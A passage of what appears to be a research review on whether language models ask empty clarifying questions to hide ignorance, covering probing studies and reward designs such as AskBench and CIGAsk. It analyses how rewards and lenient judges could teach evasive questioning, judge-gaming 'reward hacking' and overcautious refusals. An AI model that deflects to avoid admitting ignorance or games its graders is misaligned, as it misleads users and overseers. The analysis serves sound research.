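| Model | Facts: question at fault | Facts: model at fault | Maths: question at fault | Maths: model at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
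| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, extended reasoning | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

On factual questions, every model in the table was worse at recognising its own ignorance than at recognising a faulty question. But GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 admitted their limits fairly often. GPT-4o's poor result on ConfuseBench therefore seems to depend partly on the choices it was given, although the two tests also use different questions. On mathematics questions, four of the seven rows have higher scores for admitting a limit than for spotting a faulty question.

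Extended reasoning reduced Qwen3-235B's score for admitting limits in mathematics from 84.8 to zero. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning leads models to assume a solution exists and to blame the question when they fail. A score of zero doesn't confirm this, because the model would also score zero if it simply gave wrong answers. Reasoning doesn't always lower the score, since it raised Qwen3-8B's from 4.0 to 35.6 on factual questions.

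Ren and colleagues also read individual errors. One question asks for the joke phrase that someone removed from Wikipedia's page about dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer in the page's history, which the models couldn't consult. Models often called the question "vague" or "unverifiable". They were right not to guess, but they blamed the question for their own lack of knowledge.

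The prompt may have encouraged this with its instruction to reason only from information in the question. The question about dragons doesn't contain the answer, so a model that follows this instruction too literally could treat the question as incomplete, even though the prompt correctly defines the two kinds of uncertainty elsewhere.

Models also made the reverse mistake of blaming themselves when the question was at fault. One problem compares how much chocolate Marissa and Ruiz make but never gives either amount. Models introduced symbols for the missing amounts and then blamed themselves for failing to work them out. When asked what people born deaf hear when they think, a model blamed its lack of access to studies, although the question has no single answer. If models blamed requests only to protect their reputation, they would have no reason to make this mistake. These errors suggest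 that models are generally bad at identifying why they can't answer.

In a version of the test where "I don't know" was the only way to decline, two models declined about as many questions from one collection as when they could choose between the two causes. So a model that blames the dragon question might well reply "I don't know" if that were the option. But "I don't know" also covered faulty questions, so it wasn't necessarily an admission of the model's own ignorance.

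Training can make models better at identifying whether the problem or their own limits caused a failure. For training, Ren and colleagues used 5,000 mathematics problems, some unchanged, some made extremely hard, and some with information removed. The model earned 1 point for a right answer or for naming the right cause, earned 0 for admitting a limit on a problem it had failed to solve, and lost 1 for anything else. This raised the score of the small model Qwen3-4B for admitting limits from 23.3 to 53.5 in mathematics and from 7.6 to 20.7 on factual questions, with no loss of accuracy. Given a hard problem about placing 2,500 kings on a chessboard, the model faulted the problem for lacking a neat formula before training, but admitted afterwards that it could not solve it.

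This improvement doesn't show whether the untrained model was mistaken or evasive. Training could have taught it to recognise its limits, or to report limits it already recognised.

### Does anything inside the model register ignorance?

A question can be evasive only if the model has some internal signal that it doesn't know the answer, and that signal can influence its reply. Researchers can look for this signal in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

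The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the model's hidden state. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, with a question about each fact in both Arabic and English. They sampled eight answers to each question from five open models. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were.

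Aijaz and colleagues then trained probes for three of the models on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answered. Given one known fact and one that the model had failed on in all eight attempts, the probes picked out the known one 89% to 95% of the time. Predictions based only on the question's length or only on its subject's popularity were right at most 60% of the time. This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about ignorance, but only for the extremes, because they didn't test the probes on facts that a model gets right some of the time.

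They also found that how often a model admits ignorance depends on the language of the question. Llama-3.1-8B replied "I don't know" to 51.5% of the Arabic questions whose answers it didn't know, but to only 5.0% of the English ones. All five models admitted ignorance more often in Arabic than in English. Llama can evidently admit ignorance, but whether it does depends on something besides not knowing the answer. In English it usually gives a wrong answer instead, which is evidence of guessing rather than evasive questioning.

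A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so to show that a signal affects the reply, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the reply changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features became active for names the model knew, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and others for unfamiliar names, such as the invented basketball player Wilson Brown and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

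They then asked the smallest Gemma model 100 questions about unfamiliar players, films, songs and cities. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" feature made it refuse almost all of them, and even a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "familiar" feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

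Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the model before its chat training, so training a chatbot to admit ignorance seems to use a signal that is already present. This supports the idea that a model can register ignorance in a way that affects its reply.

But the signal concerns names, and a model can recognize a name without having learned the fact in question. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to treat questions as unanswerable by default, and features for familiar names switch that default off. This can lead it to invent a paper by a researcher whose name it recognizes. Adam Kalai's birthday may be a similar case, since a model could have been trained on many texts about his research but none that gave the date. The signal might then indicate "known", and the model would have no internal sign of ignorance to conceal.

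*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In the small models it examines, hidden states showed whether the model would refuse or make something up, but were much less useful for predicting whether an answer was correct. They improved predictions based on features of the prompt, such as the question's category, by at most about 3 percentage points. The paper argues that the model must represent its choice to refuse, because it makes that choice, but needn't represent whether its answer is correct.

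This contradicts Aijaz and colleagues less than it seems to. They compared facts that a model reliably gets right with facts it never gets right, while the small-model study looked for differences between individual questions that the difficulty of their category didn't explain. A model may detect that it knows little about obscure people without detecting that it lacks this particular date. If so, it could honestly say "I may not know this", but it couldn't be sure that asking a clarifying question is pointless.

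*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) warns against concluding too quickly that a model knows more than it shows. When models wrote ordinary answers, a classifier that used ten features of the visible text did at least as well as probes of the hidden state. To find hidden knowledge, researchers have to rule out that the reply already reveals it. In one case that passes this check, a model judged where an ant would end up after a few moves on a grid, and a probe separated right from wrong positions better than the model's own judgement did. On longer paths, which the model couldn't follow, the probe found almost nothing.

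### Can ignorance and ambiguity be told apart inside a model?

A signal for ignorance isn't enough to tell whether a model that blames the request is hiding its ignorance or making an honest mistake. If the same signal also became active for ambiguous requests, the model could mistake its own ignorance for ambiguity, because the signal would indicate that it couldn't answer but not why.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, looked for separate signals in six open models. They used mathematics problems with missing information, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. They trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another. If the probe also works on the second set, the two sets probably share a signal.

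Probes worked well between sets of the same kind. Those trained on one set of faulty mathematics problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on the questions that nobody can answer scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets. This gap may reflect separate signals in the model, or just the distinctive words in the unanswerable questions. A classifier given only the words, and nothing from inside the model, recognised those questions with a score of 0.94.

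When Kamiński and colleagues removed from the hidden states whatever the words could predict, the scores on the mathematics set rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. The apparent separation also depended on which layer they examined. They describe the question as unresolved. Even a clear result would have been only indirectly relevant here, because a question nobody can answer differs from one whose answer a particular model lacks.

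*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that probes found distinct signals in a model's hidden states for whether a mathematics problem was solvable and whether the model would say so. A model can therefore contain information that a problem has no solution and still not report it. Concealed ignorance would have a similar structure, with one signal for the missing fact and another for the decision to mention it. But the paper is about flaws in the problem, so it doesn't show that models leave their own limits unreported in this way.

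### Asking the model why it asked

The most direct approach is to ask a model why it put a question to the user, but even an admission that it was hiding its ignorance could be invented. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from an invented explanation. Its experiments therefore planted the representation of a known concept in a model's hidden state and checked whether the model reported it. Models did so in some settings.

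The same applies to written reasoning. A line such as "I don't know the date, so I'll ask which Adam Kalai they mean" would be stronger evidence than a later explanation, because the model wrote it before asking the question. It would still need checking, for instance by deleting the line and seeing whether the model asks anyway. A model that wrote no such line might still be evasive, since not everything that influences a reply appears in the reasoning.

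OpenAI has experimented with training models to confess. After its answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and whether it took any shortcuts. The reward for the report depends only on honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the model's reward. A confession that the model had asked a question to avoid saying "I don't know" would be useful evidence, especially if the model didn't confess the same thing about useful questions. But confessions can't reveal ignorance that the model doesn't detect.

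Error is currently a better-supported explanation than evasion for most cases in which models blame the request. Models mistake their own ignorance for an unclear request and vice versa, their choices change with the prompt, and weaker models tend to do worst. Research on hidden states shows that some models could be evasive, because they can detect some kinds of ignorance in themselves and act on it. But none of these studies compares the signals before an empty question with those before an honest "I don't know".

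### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could make that comparison with an open-weight model, since they would need to read and change its hidden states. They would need four kinds of request, sorted by what that particular model knows:

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear request | The female singer on the recording of "Gimme Shelter" | Adam Kalai's birthday |
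| Ambiguous request | The carryforward amount, with a table covering two years | The female singer on "Gimme Shelter", if the model knows neither |

Repeated sampling would show which facts the model knows. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether a model knows the answer when the question is unclear, so the researchers would have to check each meaning of an ambiguous request separately. The paper also distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear questions with several right answers, such as "Name a song by the Rolling Stones". The researchers should leave out these clear questions, because varied answers to them indicate neither ambiguity nor ignorance.

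Another way to check whether a request is really ambiguous is to clarify it and see if the model becomes less uncertain. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, clarifying questions labelled as ambiguous reduced Llama3-8B's uncertainty by 37%, while questions labelled as knowledge gaps showed the smallest reduction. A request with a known answer that was labelled as ambiguous would be mislabelled if clarifying it didn't greatly reduce the model's uncertainty.

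The researchers would next train one probe for ignorance and another for ambiguity. Each would need examples from all four groups, so that the ignorance probe couldn't succeed by detecting ambiguity, or vice versa. Both would have to work on new subjects and beat a classifier given only the words. If no pair of probes passed, there would be no evidence that the model distinguishes ignorance from ambiguity, and the claim that it conceals its ignorance would lose most of its support.

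If the probes did pass, the model would reply freely to clear requests whose answers it didn't know. Most replies would be guesses. If it asked a question 2% of the time, the researchers would need 10,000 requests to collect 200 questions. Aijaz and colleagues' collection is large enough for this, since every model they tested lacked at least two thirds of the facts in it. The two explanations predict different results for the questions collected:

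| Measurement or change | If the model is mistaken | If the question is evasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity signal before the question | Strong | Weak |
| Ignorance signal before the question | Weak or strong | Strong |
| Weaken the ambiguity signal | It stops asking | It still asks |
| Tell the model that the name has only one meaning | It stops asking | It asks something else, or admits ignorance |
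| Make "I don't know" as acceptable as a question | It still asks | It admits ignorance |

Weakening the ignorance signal would be less informative, because it would stop evasive questions and also sincere ones that come from ignorance. Ignorance can produce a sincere mistake, as when Belief-Augmented Generation led models to explain their conflicting guesses by inventing film adaptations. Weakening the other signal would stop only the sincere questions. The researchers would also have to make equally large changes in random directions for comparison, because any large enough change to a hidden state can disrupt a reply.

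Some results would fall between the two columns. For example, training might have linked the ignorance signal directly to a stock phrase such as "Could you give me more details?", so that the model never compares asking with admitting ignorance. The question would still count as evasive if the model admitted its ignorance once that became as acceptable as asking, even if the model had never planned to hide it.

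Outside researchers can't examine the hidden states of closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, but they can run the tests in the last two rows of the table and compare the results with those for clear requests that the model can answer.

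## How rewards can teach a model to ask empty questions

Training makes a model more likely to give whatever kind of reply scores well, so a model could learn to ask empty questions without anyone intending it. A model that doesn't know something can guess, admit it, or ask a question, and which of these it learns to do depends on how each one scores. In preference training the scores come from people, and researchers have done some work on how people react when someone answers their question with another question.

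### Why a question goes down well

In *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2020), Bradford Bitterly and Maurice Schweitzer describe eight experiments on deflection, or answering a question with a question. They found that deflecting reduces trust and liking less than declining to answer does, and harms a person's reputation less than being caught lying.

In one set-up, described in an article from Bitterly's university, HKUST (2022), participants were selling a painting and could charge more if the buyer already owned a piece from the same collection. When sellers asked whether they did, the buyer (a research assistant with a script) told the truth, refused to say, told a lie that the seller later discovered, or deflected by asking "How much do you want for this piece?" Sellers liked and trusted the honest buyers but charged them more. Buyers who deflected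 paid less than the honest ones, and sellers liked and trusted them more than those who refused to answer.

Deflecting a question with another question seems to work because it looks like curiosity. Bitterly told Knowledge at Wharton that most people who were deflected never went back to their original question, even when they had a financial incentive to. Asking questions also makes a good impression in general. In three studies of live conversations, *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* (Huang, Yeomans and colleagues, 2017) found that people who asked more questions, especially follow-up questions, were better liked by their conversation partners.

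People can also fail to notice when a speaker hasn't answered the question. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, showed 333 people a mock political debate in which one speaker always gave the same answer about health care. When the moderator had asked about health care, 85% of viewers could later pick out the question from a list of four. When the question was about illegal drugs, only 45% could, and most of the others thought it had been about health care. Viewers told to think about how much they liked the speakers did no better than guessing, at 25%, while those told to check whether the speakers answered the question reached 69%.

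In another study, a speaker who dodged the question fluently got better ratings than one who answered it with pauses and "um"s (3.24 versus 2.78 on a six-point scale).

We can only infer that people who rate chatbots' replies behave the same way, and there are reasons to doubt it. The buyer in the art sale withheld a known answer, and people may resent that more than "I don't know", which withholds nothing. The speakers in the debate dodged by making a statement on a related subject, not by asking a question. Raters can also see the user's request, and when Rogers and Norton kept the moderator's question on the screen, the share of viewers who remembered it after a dodge rose from 39% to 88%.

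A rater can look back at the request and see that "Which Adam Kalai do you mean?" doesn't answer it, but that is true of every clarifying question. To mark this question down, the rater has to know that the model can't provide the date, and nothing on the screen shows that.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic explained that its earlier assistant often gave evasive replies to harmful requests because raters had preferred such replies. Anthropic trained the new models using judgements about harmlessness from a language model that followed written principles. It also told the people who compared the resulting models to prefer the less evasive reply if both were equally harmless.

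*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how such habits can grow. The model that predicts people's ratings only approximates them. Training against it improves replies by people's standards at first, but later the assistant learns to exploit the model's errors and can become repetitive or overcautious. Both precedents concern caution and refusals, so they show that ratings can produce evasion, but not that they produce empty questions.

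### Why answering at once usually scores better

Ratings can also discourage questions. A rater usually compares two replies without seeing how the conversation continues. If one reply answers and the other asks, the answer looks complete even if it assumes the wrong meaning, while the rater can't yet see whether the question would help. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so rarely ask, though they call it speculation.

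Zhang and colleagues instead let raters reply to the question and judge the answer that follows. They simulate this with several users who send the same request but mean different things. In the "Gimme Shelter" example, the answer "Merry Clayton" satisfies the user who meant the recording but not the one who meant the tour, so it scores 0.5. Asking which one the user means can satisfy both and score 1. If the model knows neither singer, the guess and the question both score 0, and they break ties in favour of answering directly.

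An empty question therefore earns no reward under this scheme, except by luck. But the scheme doesn't reward honesty either. "I don't know" matches nobody's expected answer, so the model learns to guess.

Right-or-wrong grading also discourages models from admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though it may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer with some made-up facts. They also prove that if a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Such grading gives no credit for a clarifying question either, which may be one reason the models in Su and Cardie's experiment almost never asked one.

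The remedy they propose is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction $t$ confident, and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" scores 0. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with four equally likely dates for the birthday would expect $0.25 - 0.75 \times 3 = -2$ points from guessing, so it should say that it doesn't know.

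This works if "I don't know" is the only alternative to answering. If the model instead asks "Which Adam Kalai do you mean?" and the grader treats that as abstaining, the question also scores 0, and the grading gives the model no reason to prefer the honest reply. Other parts of training would decide between them, including raters who may like questions. If the grader adds even 0.1 for engaging with the user, the empty question scores higher. Under ordinary grading, guessing scores higher than either reply, so the score for a question matters more once wrong guesses are penalized. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that asking questions is one of several ways to signal uncertainty, and that "correct, incorrect or I don't know" is an incomplete list.

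### When an empty question pays

Suppose that no reply from the user could help. Let $G$ be the expected score for guessing, $A$ the score for "I don't know", and $B$ the score for asking a question, which is negative if asking has a cost. If the scores add up over the conversation, the model can get:

- $G$ by guessing, or $B + G$ by asking and then guessing;
- $A$ by abstaining, or $B + A$ by asking and then abstaining.

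Asking first is worth it only if $B$ is above zero, so even a small cost should discourage empty questions, as with REVOIR.

A reward scheme can teach a model to ask empty questions in two ways. It can reward the model just for asking, which led to less useful questions in an experiment with a training method called CIGAsk. Or it can score the same final reply differently depending on whether a question came before it.

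*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, which is designed to test and train clarifying questions, along with a reward of the second kind. The test cases start as ordinary exam questions in mathematics, medicine, science and logic. In 400 of them, a language model removes details that the answer depends on and lists what it removed. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" In the other 400, the language model leaves the question complete but adds false claims that the tested model has to correct.

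A second language model acts as judge and user. It decides whether each reply is a question or a final answer, grades answers, and responds to questions by revealing only what the tested model asked for. The training reward depends on when the model answers and what it asks:

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
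| Before the last | Asks about some of them | +0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Last | Gives a right answer | +1.0 |
| Last | Gives a wrong answer | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues don't work out what these numbers imply for a model that lacks the answer, but the calculation is short. Take a conversation with two turns, assume that the rewards add up, and let $p$ be the chance that the model's final answer is right. An empty question followed by an answer earns

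$$-0.8 + p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.8.$$

Answering at once earns −2.0, even if the answer is right, so asking an empty question is the better choice at every value of $p$. Even a model that is certain of the answer would do better to ask something pointless first, which would earn it 0.2.

| Strategy over two turns | Total reward | If $p = 0.25$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer at once | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Say "I don't know" at once | −2.0 | −2.0 |
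| Ask an empty question, then say "I don't know" | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Ask an empty question, then guess | $2p - 1.8$ | −1.3 |
| Ask about every missing detail, then answer | $2p$ | 0.5 |

The rows for "I don't know" rest on a further assumption, because AskBench has no category for that reply. The judge must classify each reply as a question or a final answer, and the rows assume it would treat "I don't know" as a wrong final answer, which seems the closer fit. If the judge classified it as a question on the first turn, it would score −0.8, the same as an empty question.

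The calculation also assumes that conversations in training end when the model gives a final answer, as they do in testing, and that the rewards from each turn are added together. The paper states neither assumption. If training compared only the first turns, an empty question would still score higher than answering at once (−0.8 against −2.0). Longer conversations make empty questions less attractive. With three turns, a model that asks two empty questions before answering gets $2p - 2.6$, which is better than answering at once only if $p$ is above 0.3.

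Zhao and colleagues trained the model only on requests with something missing or false in them, so it could nearly always get a higher reward than an empty question would bring. The reward is 1.8 higher for asking about all the missing details than for asking about none, so it should mostly teach the model to ask useful questions.

I see two remaining problems with the scheme, though "problem" depends on how the trained model is used.

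One cause is that training included no clear requests, so the model never saw a case where it should answer immediately. This matters because users will also send it clear requests.

The other is that the reward ignores whether the model can use the reply. Suppose the missing detail is whether the user means the recording of "Gimme Shelter" or the tour, and the model doesn't know the singer on either. Asking which one they mean is then empty, but it earns 1.0. The wrong answer that follows earns −1.0, so the total is 0. Saying "I don't know" right away earns −2.0. A small model facing hard medical questions may often be in this position.

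The penalty for empty questions also depends on the judge recognising them. When Zhao and colleagues had three judge models score the same 50 conversations, pairs of judges agreed on the final answer 96% to 98% of the time, but on the scores for earlier turns only 60% to 80%. Suppose a judge has probability $s$ of crediting "Could you tell me more about the patient?" with covering every missing detail. The question then earns $1.0s - 0.8(1-s) = 1.8s - 0.8$ on average, which is positive when $s$ is above about 0.44. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for replies like this, which satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its purpose.

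AskBench at least checks what a question is about. *Abstain-R1* points out that some earlier methods encouraged follow-up clarifications without checking that they identified the key missing information.

### Simulated users who give too much away

Whether a vague question is rewarded also depends on the user simulator. If the simulated user in the carryforward case replied "the end of 2019" to any question, "Could you clarify?" would get the same reward as "2018 or 2019?", and training would not teach the model to be specific.

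Many simulators are generous in this way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares them with real people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users tended to give all the relevant information at the start and to cooperate patiently when the agent made mistakes. Agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that researchers who train assistants with simulated users consistently use role-playing language models, even though these are more predictable and cooperative than people.

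A simulated user that leaks the answer does more damage. Suppose the model doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday and asks which Adam Kalai the user means. If the simulator has the birthday and includes it in its reply, training rewards the model for asking a clarifying question to cover a gap in its knowledge. Zhang and colleagues guard against this in their tests by counting a question as a failure if the simulated reply contains the answer. They also fail questions that the simulated user finds don't address the ambiguity.

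Other researchers make the simulated user less forthcoming. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the user reveals a detail only when a question precisely matches it. "Roughly how much do you want to spend?" gets the budget, but a general question about requirements for a meal gets one matching detail at most. Asking again gets "I mentioned that earlier" or the same information, and no further credit. The simulator in *MultiVerse* (2026) declines questions about anything outside its list of hidden details, so an agent can't get facts from the user that it should look up. That rule separates ambiguity in the request from gaps in the agent's knowledge quite well.

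Reticence doesn't help if the reward itself can't tell a useful reply from a useless one. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward a question according to how much the user's reply changes the model's next message. If that message has $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left[\log \pi(y_k \mid h, o, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h, \varnothing, y_{<k})\right],$$

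where $\pi$ is the model's probability for a token, $h$ the conversation so far, $o$ the user's reply, and $\varnothing$ the placeholder "No information found" in its place.

A user's reply can change the model's next message without bringing the model closer to an answer. Suppose the model asks what the user needs the birthday for, the user says "a card", and the model writes back about cards. If the reply raises the probability of two of the message's twenty tokens from 1% to 50% and leaves the others unchanged, the reward is $2 \ln 50 / 20 \approx 0.39$, even though the model still doesn't know the date. Kong and colleagues prove that success requires some minimum of this information gain, but the gain doesn't guarantee success.

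Kong and colleagues therefore combine information gain with a reward for completing the task. Their method compares several attempts at the same request, and gives information gain the most weight when all the attempts get the same task score. This is meant to credit "honorable failures", in which the agent asks well but can't finish the job. But when the model can't answer a request, every attempt fails and the scores are also identical. Only information gain then distinguishes the attempts, so training favours the questions whose replies changed the next message most. This follows from the formula, but Kong and colleagues don't report it as a result. They found that high information gain was concentrated on turns relevant to the task, which suggests that the problem may be limited in practice.

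Another approach is to ignore the conversation and check the result. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents trained on a judge's scores may learn to hold convincing conversations without getting the task done. It instead compares the final state of a database with the correct one. An empty question gets no reward under this check because it doesn't change the database, and an honest "I can't do this" usually gets none either.

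### What training has produced so far

The AskBench results cover two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that Zhao and colleagues trained with one of these rewards. They trained one version on requests with missing details and the other on requests with false claims. A question is redundant here if the model asks it after dealing with every item on the list.

| Test and model | Right answers | Every item dealt with before answering | Conversations with a redundant question |
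| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing details: untrained | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Missing details: trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Missing details: trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |
| False claims: untrained | 44.3% | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| False claims: trained on missing details | 62.8% | 64.1% | 21.0% |
| False claims: trained on false claims | 54.8% | 89.4% | 46.3% |

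The reward mostly worked as intended on missing details. Accuracy nearly doubled, and the version trained for that task still rarely asked redundant questions. On false claims, the version trained for the task asked a redundant question in almost half of its conversations, and in 68.8% of the medical ones. It also gave fewer correct answers than the version trained on missing details.

The paper's example of a good conversation includes such a question. A user wrongly believes that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin. The assistant corrects this, then asks whether the user meant metformin, which the user had already named. The user says yes, and the assistant gives an answer it could have given right after the correction.

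The reward may explain some of these questions. If "the last turn" means the last one allowed, a model that has corrected every claim in its first message loses 2.0 points by answering on the second of three turns, but only 0.8 by asking another question. This is conjecture, and the 3.0% rate on missing details is evidence against a strong effect.

Scoring can require a question more directly. In a stricter version of the test, the first reply must be a question and nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered immediately in 387 of 400 cases with false claims and scored 1.0% for accuracy, although it had dealt with every false claim 73.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues present this version as a stress test, not a model of normal conversation.

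They also tried the models on IN3, a collection of vague and clear tasks for AI agents. The untrained model responded directly to every clear task. After training, one version did so 62.5% of the time and the other 50%. We would expect this from training without clear requests. However, all the rates they report for clear tasks are multiples of 12.5%, or one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight such tasks. IN3 also has no reference answers, so the results don't show whether the models asked more when they lacked the answer.

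Training on false claims also raised the model's score on complete medical exam questions from 65.3% to 99.2%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. This gain is somewhat suspect, because practice at correcting false claims seems unlikely to teach a small model that much medicine. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the exam, so the model may have learned to write answers that this judge accepts. The checks with other judges covered only the test with missing details.

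Researchers have observed training that increases needless questions, and Liang and colleagues observed preference training that replaced admissions of uncertainty, mostly with false assurances. The idea that training can also replace "I don't know" with empty questions is inferred only from the incentives. Researchers could test it by giving a model clear questions that it can't answer, before and after training, and checking whether it starts questioning the user where it used to say "I don't know". They could also give it clear questions that it can answer, to see whether it has just learned a habit of asking.

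## Training models to ask when it helps and to admit ignorance when it does not

A training reward can discourage empty questions only if it depends on whether the user's reply helps. For the birthday question, the reward also has to make "I don't know" a better choice than a guess. Most published methods meet only one of these requirements.

### Scoring a question by its reply

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to train a model to ask clarifying questions. The researchers used everyday requests, such as which wine goes best with steak, and invented users with different tastes. GPT-4 could see each user's description and wrote an ideal response. A smaller model, which couldn't see the description, held ten practice conversations with a simulated user. The researchers kept the conversation that most raised the original model's probability of writing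 the ideal response, and trained the model on it. After two rounds, the trained model's responses beat the original's on 72% of tasks.

Andukuri and colleagues warn that a model trained only to ask good questions may lose the ability to respond and always ask questions instead, so they also trained theirs on responses. The method keeps the best of ten conversations even if none of the questions helped. It also can't teach a model anything about knowledge gaps, because the missing information is always something the user knows.

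CIGAsk, from September 2026, scores each question separately. Li and colleagues use a copy of the model that training doesn't change to calculate how probable the correct answer is after the user's reply. Then they delete the reply and calculate the probability again. The gain is the natural logarithm of the first probability minus the natural logarithm of the second. It is nearly the same as $G$, the measure for testers who know the correct answer.

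The model earns 0.3 times this gain for the question, with the gain limited to between −0.5 and 2. It earns up to 1 point for the final answer, depending on how much the answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer.

The model learns when to ask from a separate bonus, which depends on whether a request is labeled ambiguous or clear. It gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly.

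In the carryforward example, the user gave no new information when asked for "more context", but gave the date when asked "Which period are you asking about?" If the frozen model gives the right figure a probability of 0.5 without the date and 1 with it, the gain is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the question scores about 0.21. The table shows the same calculation for the birthday and "Gimme Shelter" examples, for a model that knows neither singer.

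| Conversation | Gain from reply | Bonus | Answer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carryforward: asks which period, answers correctly | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.51 |
| Carryforward: asks for "more context", answers wrongly | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Carryforward: answers wrongly at once | none | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Birthday: asks which Adam Kalai, answers wrongly | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Birthday: answers wrongly at once | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
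| "Gimme Shelter": asks which version, answers wrongly | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.51 |
| "Gimme Shelter": answers wrongly at once | none | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

CIGAsk therefore discourages the empty question about the birthday only because the request is labeled clear, and it encourages the equally empty question about the song. As with information gain in general, a reply that only shortens a long list of possible singers can earn as much reward as one that settles the carryforward figure.

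The model also has no way to abstain, since its instructions list three actions: think, clarify and answer. If it answered "I don't know", it would get zero for the answer, the same as for a wrong one, so it does better to guess.

These totals show which behavior the training favors, but not how strongly. Before training on the scores, Li and colleagues rescale the gains separately from the other parts of the score, by comparing the questions asked in five attempts at the same request. This rescaling can magnify small accidental differences between equally useless replies, which makes the label-based penalty more important.

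### What CIGAsk's model learned

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about company accounts and tested it on 1,952 more. Training on example conversations, before reinforcement learning, produced a model that never asked clarifying questions. An untrained model that could choose between asking and answering asked for clarification on 41.0% of the clear requests and only 32.9% of the ambiguous ones.

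They then repeated the reinforcement learning with parts of the reward removed. The table gives the answer score (F1, from 0 to 1) for all requests and for those where the model had asked a question.

| Reward | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | F1 after asking | F1 overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 | 0.795 |
| Without the information reward | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.700 | 0.744 |
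| Without the ambiguity bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.733 | 0.736 |
| Without either | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.657 | 0.683 |
| Model in training replaces the frozen copy | 23.3% | 9.8% | 0.359 | 0.607 |

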